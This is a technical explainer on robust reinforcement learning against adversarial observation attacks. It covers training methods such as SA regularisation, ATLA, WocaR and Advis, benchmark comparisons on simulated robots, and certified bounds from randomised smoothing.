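Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a shelf. If it stops, its return from there on is 5, and if it drives on, it collides and its return is −50. Given the true reading, the policy always stops, so the normal value is 5. If the most damaging permitted false reading lowers the probability of stopping to 0.8, the worst-case value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6.

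In a small problem, a program can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the correct ones. This procedure evaluates a given policy, but finding the best policy is harder.

### Why the best policy may need memory

Suppose a robot is in one of two aisles and must turn left in the left aisle and right in the right aisle. The attacker can make either aisle look like the other. Let q₁ be the probability that the robot turns left when the reading shows the left aisle, and q₂ the probability that it turns left when the reading shows the right aisle.

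In the left aisle, the attacker shows whichever reading makes a left turn less likely, so the robot succeeds with probability min(q₁, q₂). In the right aisle, it succeeds with probability 1 − max(q₁, q₂). A robot that trusts its readings (q₁ = 1, q₂ = 0) always fails, and one that tosses a coin succeeds half the time in both aisles. A robot that always turns left always succeeds in the left aisle and always fails in the right. No choice of q₁ and q₂ is best in both aisles.

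Zhang and colleagues proved that in state-adversarial problems, a randomized policy may beat every deterministic one, and there may be no policy based only on the current observation that is best in every state. Neither can happen in an ordinary Markov decision process.

A robot that remembers which way it drove at the last junction knows which aisle it is in and can ignore the reading. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, by largely the same team (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), demonstrated the benefit of memory in a small grid with traps. An attacker who could only report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. The agent stored its policy as a table, so a neural network could not have caused the failure.

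If the attacker's rule stays fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each observation is only evidence about a hidden state. The best policy generally depends on earlier observations and actions. A standard solver found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned almost the full reward against the attacker in the grid. Such solvers can't handle problems as large as controlling the simulated robots, and the result doesn't cover an attacker who changes the rule in response.

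### Penalising changes in the action

The 2020 paper also gave a practical training method, based on the idea that false readings do little harm if they barely change the agent's actions. For two sets of action probabilities, the total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, or half the score D in Lin and colleagues' detector. The drop in value under the worst attack is at most

α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

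where α depends only on γ and the largest possible reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the original constant. The corrected one is 2R_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the size of the largest reward. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, α is 20,000 instead of the original 19,802.

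The size of the number matters more than the correction. With these values, no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if an attack shifts the action probabilities by less than 1%. The bound is a good reason to keep the shifts small, but it is rarely a useful guarantee.

The robots' policies choose an action by adding Gaussian noise with covariance C to an average action μ(s). The method, SA regularisation, adds a penalty to the training objective:

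½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Each term is the largest KL divergence that the attacker can cause in that state. To estimate it, the program either searches for the worst false reading or computes bounds on the network's possible outputs for readings in B(s). The second technique, convex relaxation, overestimates the change but accounts for every reading in B(s).

Zhang and colleagues combined the penalty with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. On a simulated humanoid with 376 readings, the lowest average reward under their attacks rose from 884 to 6,074, and the reward without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624. Simply attacking the agent during training worked very badly. Hopper's reward without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174 when they attacked half the training steps, and to 6 when they attacked all of them.

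The penalty applies to each step separately, regardless of where the robot is. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. On that route, a very small change in direction is enough to cause disaster. A smooth policy may still take it, because the penalty doesn't reward keeping a distance from the bomb.

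### Training against a learned attacker

In the 2021 paper, the agent trains against an attacker that looks ahead, which earlier training had lacked. This attacker learns against a fixed agent, as Gleave and colleagues' blocker did, but it acts by giving the agent false readings within the budget. Its reward is the negative of the agent's.

These learned attackers were much stronger than earlier ones. The strongest previous attack cut an ordinary HalfCheetah's reward to 489, roughly what a robot gets for standing still. The learned attacker made it run backwards, which brought its reward down to −660.

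Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) updates the attacker against the current agent, then the agent against the current attacker, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues tried it with policies that use only the current readings and with LSTM networks, which have a memory. They trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness. In the table, the first number in each cell is the reward without an attack, and the second is the lowest average reward under any of hundreds of attackers.

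| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA regularisation | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and SA regularisation | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

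Without training against an attacker, memory helped the agent little, and on HalfCheetah it made the result worse. This is unsurprising, because training only on true readings doesn't teach an agent to handle false ones. With ATLA, memory improved the worst result on all three robots.

SA regularisation halved the normal reward on HalfCheetah, whereas the combined method reduced it by only 13%. The smoothness penalty and the learned attacker can't replace each other. On Hopper, no penalty weight tested matched ATLA, and the largest reduced the normal reward to 1,436. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings, ATLA without memory scored only 33 under attack, compared with 2,511 for SA regularisation. Combining the two and adding memory raised the score to 3,765.

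The 2026 analysis by Andam and colleagues helps explain why such combinations work. They derived upper limits on the loss under attack for two other training methods. Each limit is the sum of that method's own objective and the smoothness penalty, so optimising only one term leaves the other free to grow. Their training program also adjusts the penalty's weight, raising it while the agent falls short of a robustness target and lowering it afterwards, so designers don't have to search for a fixed value.

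### Worst-case values without an attacker

ATLA has to train a second learner, and the attacker's task may be harder than the agent's. WocaR, the method of Liang and colleagues, estimates the worst case from the agent's ordinary experience instead. It trains a network to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the worst-case return after taking action a in state s, and A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted false reading could cause in the next state. Convex relaxation gives a set that contains A_adv(s′) but may also include actions that no attacker could cause, which makes the estimate more conservative. The agent learns to prefer actions with high ordinary and worst-case values, and a smoothness penalty has the most weight in states where a bad action would greatly reduce the return.

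On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues reported that WocaR achieved 20% more worst-case reward than PA-ATLA, the strongest method at the time, with about half the training data and running time. PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA in which the attacker first chooses a harmful action, and a separate calculation then finds false readings that lead the agent to take it. The robot trained with PA-ATLA hopped on one leg, while the one trained with WocaR lowered its body.

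Advis, the adversarial importance sampling of Andam and colleagues, goes a step further and doesn't need the extra network either. It reweights episodes that the agent has already recorded. If the agent took action aₜ in state sₜ, the weight of the episode is

ρ = Πₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_old is the policy that recorded the episode. For π_wc, the program takes the lowest probability that an attacker could give to a better-than-average action and the highest that an attacker could give to a worse one.

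Suppose an episode has two steps and returns 10 if the agent takes the good action both times, and 0 otherwise. The agent normally takes the good action with probability 0.8, and an attacker could lower this to 0.6. About 64 of 100 recorded episodes will succeed. Each successful episode gets a weight of (0.6 / 0.8)² = 0.5625, so the estimated average return under attack is 0.64 × 0.5625 × 10 = 3.6, which matches the exact value, 0.6² × 10.

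In long episodes, the weights can become extreme. An episode with 20 bad actions and no good ones would get a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Andam and colleagues therefore use short segments of episodes, lower-variance estimators, and a perturbation budget that grows gradually during training. They can train the agent to raise the worst-case estimate or to reduce the gap between that estimate and the normal return. No version was best on every robot.

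### Six methods under the same attackers

Andam and colleagues compared Advis with five earlier methods, using the 2,328 learned attackers per agent described in the opening section. Radial, the only method not yet introduced, trains on a worst-case version of PPO's objective. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under the strongest attack and its standard deviation across episodes. Rewards are averaged over the middle half of the episodes. The last column compares training time on HalfCheetah with ordinary PPO's.

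| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularisation | 3,555 / 1,129 ± 917 | 6,129 / 401 ± 2,097 | 4,903 / 3,796 ± 92 | 1.9 |
| Radial | 3,487 / 859 ± 52 | 3,114 / 543 ± 658 | 4,054 / 4,028 ± 533 | 2.0 |
| ATLA | 3,261 / 869 ± 52 | 6,132 / 222 ± 1,862 | 5,401 / 343 ± 470 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,106 / 615 ± 71 | 5,781 / 1,624 ± 1,286 | 4,294 / 1,934 ± 1,098 | 3.9 |
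| WocaR | 3,317 / 596 ± 499 | 6,403 / 185 ± 1,907 | 5,666 / −89 ± 162 | 2.1 |
| Advis | 2,600 / 1,569 ± 267 | 4,627 / 2,155 ± 1,463 | 4,781 / 4,111 ± 729 | 1.4 |

Advis had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots and trained fastest. But its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is only 2%, and another set of runs could reverse it because each method was trained only three times. On Walker2d, the standard deviation of 1,463 means that individual episodes could still go very badly. SA regularisation did better than Advis on Walker2d when Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers.

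WocaR did much worse here than PA-ATLA on Walker2d, contrary to its designers' result. Andam and colleagues wanted to isolate each method's contribution, so they did not add SA regularisation to the other methods, although earlier work had. They also used a newer version of the simulator, their own implementations and many more attackers. The table therefore underrates WocaR and ATLA as people would normally use them, and a comparison of the best combinations might rank a different method first.

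Whether the extra security justifies a lower score without attacks depends on how often attacks happen. On Hopper, Advis scores 955 points lower than SA regularisation when there is no attack and 441 points higher under the strongest attack. It would score higher on average only if the strongest attack hit more than 68% of episodes. The corresponding figures are 46% for Walker2d and 28% for HalfCheetah. Few designers would accept such a trade for a game score. For a real robot, a low return may mean a fall that destroys it, and then the reward should include that damage before anyone compares the methods.

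### Attacks linked over time

The attackers so far can choose a new offset at every step, even the opposite of the last one. Real disturbances tend to persist. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which does not blow hard from the southeast at one moment and from the northwest at the next. They add a limit on how much the offset may change from one step to the next:

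‖(ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁) − (ŝₜ − sₜ)‖ ≤ ε̄

In most of their tests, ε̄ was a fifth of the ordinary budget ε. At that rate, an offset needs at least ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. The drifting position report in the warehouse is an attack of this kind, except that nothing limited its total size.

Robots trained with WocaR tended to fall to one side under such attacks, though they stayed fairly stable under ordinary ones. Every linked attack is also an ordinary attack, so the strongest ordinary attack must do at least as much harm. Evidently, then, the attackers in the ordinary tests had failed to find the steady push. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra limit can help an attacker by narrowing the search.

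Their defence, GRAD, works like Xue and colleagues' game between message filters and attackers. Each new agent trains against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier attackers, and each new attacker trains against a mixture of the earlier agents.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD approaches an equilibrium when episodes have a limited length and the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. The proof doesn't cover their experiments, because the simulated robots choose forces on a continuous scale. In the experiments, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods against both linked and ordinary attacks. However, it takes a long time to train, so Sun and colleagues left it out of their tests of SHIFT.

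PROTECTED, which they left out for the same reason, prepares a set of policies and chooses among them while the agent is in use. Suppose one policy earns 5,000 points normally and 1,000 under attack, while another earns 3,500 and 3,000. A designer who picks one in advance gives up either 1,500 points in normal operation or 2,000 under attack. A robot that can switch loses only the reward it misses while finding out which policy does better. Finding out takes repeated trials, so switching doesn't help against a single attack that wrecks the robot. The robot also needs a trustworthy measure of its reward, and if it computes the reward from its own readings, the attacker can falsify the comparison.

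### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attacker that is too strong can also ruin training. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, it can recover from almost any false reading. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible, so the agent never earns the reward it could learn from. If there is another route, the agent should learn to take it, but if the bridge is the only way, training fails.

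Their remedy is to vary the strength of the attack from place to place. After the attack, an agent that has adapted to it must still be able to achieve

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

where Q_normal is the best achievable return without an attack, Q_worst is the best achievable under the strongest permitted attack, and α lies between 0 and 1. If these returns are 10 and −50 and α is 0.3, the attack must leave a return of at least −32 within reach. If α is 0.9, it must leave at least 4. A trained network estimates how strong an attack can be in each situation.

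α also determines how much normal performance the agent will give up for safety. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer route if the worst-case gain exceeds α / (1 − α) times the normal loss. If a detour lowers the score by 3 points on an ordinary day, an agent with α = 0.3 takes it when it raises the worst-case score by more than 1.3 points, while an agent with α = 0.7 requires a gain of more than 7.

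In a small grid where the attacker altered the agent's movements, standard worst-case planning was so cautious that the agent avoided the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 the agent reached it. In larger tasks, Schott and colleagues found that middle values of α gave policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their normal performance. These policies did better than those trained against attacks of fixed or random strength.

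A real attacker has no reason to hold back on the bridge. These attacks are therefore a way to train the agent, and a designer still has to test the finished agent against full-strength attacks.

### Smoothing and its guarantee

All the results so far come from attackers that somebody trained, and a better attacker might do more harm. Randomised smoothing gives a bound that holds for every attacker within a budget. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each reading before it chooses an action, whether or not anyone is attacking. The attacker's offsets δₜ must satisfy

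√( Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² ) ≤ ε

so ε is a budget for the whole episode. Since the noise already hides small differences, an attacker who shifts the readings by much less than σ can't change the agent's behaviour very much.

The exact form of the bound depends on a result that Kumar and colleagues proved in 2021. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) explain in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that an attacker who adapts during the episode can do no better than one who uses the whole budget on a single number at the first step. That reduces the problem to one noisy number x, whose average is 0 without the attack and ε with it.

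Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks. For each value of x, the attack multiplies its probability density by

exp( (εx − ε²/2) / σ² )

This factor grows with x, so the attack takes most from low values. In the worst case, the agent succeeds exactly when x is below some limit. That limit must be σΦ⁻¹(p), because x then falls below it with probability p. (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.) The attack raises the average of x by ε, so the probability of staying below the limit becomes

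P(success under attack) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

If an agent succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, the guarantee depends only on the ratio of the attacker's budget to the noise.

| ε/σ | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |

Doubling the noise doubles the budget for the same guarantee, but noisier readings make the agent worse at its task. If an agent's normal success rate fell from 95% to 90%, the guarantee at a ratio of 1 would fall from 74% to 61%.

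The same formula gives a bound on the average return. If the return can't be negative, one can choose several levels c₁ < c₂ < … and measure the probability pᵢ that the return reaches each. With c₀ = 0, the average return under attack is at least

Σᵢ (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) Φ( Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − ε/σ )

If an agent reaches 50 points in 95% of episodes and 100 points in 80%, the bound at a ratio of 1 is 50 × 0.741 + 50 × 0.437 = 59. With no attack, the bound would be 87.5.

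These budgets are much smaller than those in the robot tests. A change of 0.075 in all 11 of Hopper's readings, repeated for 1,000 steps, has a total ℓ2 norm of 0.075 × √11,000 = 7.9. To guarantee 74% success, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.9, which is far larger than the normalised readings. With noise of 0.1, the same guarantee covers a change of only about 0.001 per reading, roughly an eightieth of the usual budget. A useful certificate for a long episode therefore requires assuming that the attacker acts rarely or makes very small changes.

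### Certified actions and certified returns

Other certificates cover one decision at a time. CARRL, which Li and colleagues also describe, computes the lowest value each action could have across all the true states consistent with the reading, then picks the action with the highest guaranteed value. CROP adds noise to the reading many times and averages the estimated value of each action. It then calculates how far an attacker could shift the reading before a different action had the highest average.

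The smoothing argument gives this distance too. Scale the averaged values to lie between 0 and 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest. A shift of r can lower the highest to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − r/σ) at most and raise the other to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₂) + r/σ) at most. The two are equal when

r = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the action is safe against any shift smaller than 0.029.

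If an attack can't change any action in an episode, it can't change the return. But a single unprotected step removes this guarantee, because a different action may lead to states that the agent never visited in testing. Ten unprotected steps with two possible actions each may produce over 1,000 sequences of actions to check. CROP searches these possibilities to bound the return.

The problem is worse when actions are numbers, because a certificate then only bounds how much an action can change. A vehicle steered at most one degree off may be 1.7 m off course after 100 m. Liang and colleagues point out that an action can look safe now but lead to a state in which the next attack does great harm.

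An agent can also be robust without a certificate. In Pong, one of the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with a smoothness penalty scored a perfect 21 both with and without an attack. They could not certify any of its actions, however, because convex relaxation overestimates what an attacker can do, and for this agent the overestimate was too large.

### Bounds for agents that avoid risk

A bound on the average return may hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes:

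(1/β) ln E[ exp(β × return) ], with β < 0

For small β, this is close to the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β makes an uncertain return count for less. If β is −1, a certain return of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 0.57. A more negative β means greater aversion to risk.

The bound comes from the lowest score among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the normal one, a set that includes everything the attacker could cause. A transformation (the dual) turns this search into an optimisation over two numbers. The transformed problem still contains an average, which the program estimates from recorded episodes. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error, so the bound holds with 99% probability.

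The required distance depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. If the budget caps the sum of the absolute changes to the readings at ε, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where σ is the noise level. With σ = 0.05, as in the Lunar Lander tests, this limit is 0.38 for a budget of 0.05, 0.68 for 0.1 and 0.95 for 0.2. At a distance of 0.95, the set contains distributions that replace nearly all normal episodes with the worst ones, so the certified return is little higher than the worst return.

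Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. They argue that this change affects everything that follows, and Kumar and colleagues' result supports a similar simplification for average returns. But the assumption, as stated, does not cover an attacker who waits for a critical moment.

The bounds were tested on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, on CartPole, in which it balances a pole on a cart, and on a problem of deciding when to replace a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for the average return, especially at large budgets. This is to be expected, because the bound then depends mostly on the worst episodes, and risk-averse agents have fewer bad ones. Increasing risk aversion raised the bounds only up to a point, after which the agents became so cautious that their bounds fell.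 None of these tasks is as complex as controlling the simulated robots.

### When the attacker exceeds the budget

Every method here assumes a limit on the attack, called its budget. If the designer sets the budget too low, the agent is protected only against attackers weaker than the one it will face. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) reports that smoothing can defend an agent against attacks with small budgets, but that making policies robust can be ineffective against larger ones. The smoothing formula gives reason to expect this, since its guarantee falls from 74% to 9% when the budget triples.

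They recommend a second defence, an alarm for attacks too large to withstand. But a large change may not look abnormal. In their example, an agent starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state cuts the expected return from 1 to 0, but also swaps the observed frequencies of the two states, which an alarm could detect over many episodes.

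A more careful attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the more common one. The agent still sees the rarer state a third of the time, because half of two thirds is one third. Its observations are distributed exactly as usual, so no test of them can reveal the attack. The agent's expected return falls by five-sixths, to 1/6, which is slightly less damage than the attacker could do without staying hidden.

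A small perturbation budget covers neither this attack, which replaces one state with another, nor SHIFT's false images. Raising the budget to include every possible state would make the agent's readings useless. A majority certificate like AME's tolerates completely false inputs, but only if most of the sources are uncompromised.

A check against protected sensors can set a limit that the attacker has to stay within. In the pipe network with two protected meters, the residual test limited how far an attacker could change the third reading. An agent trained to withstand the largest such change would be prepared for every attack that the check lets through. A budget taken from a published benchmark is not based on what the attacker can do.
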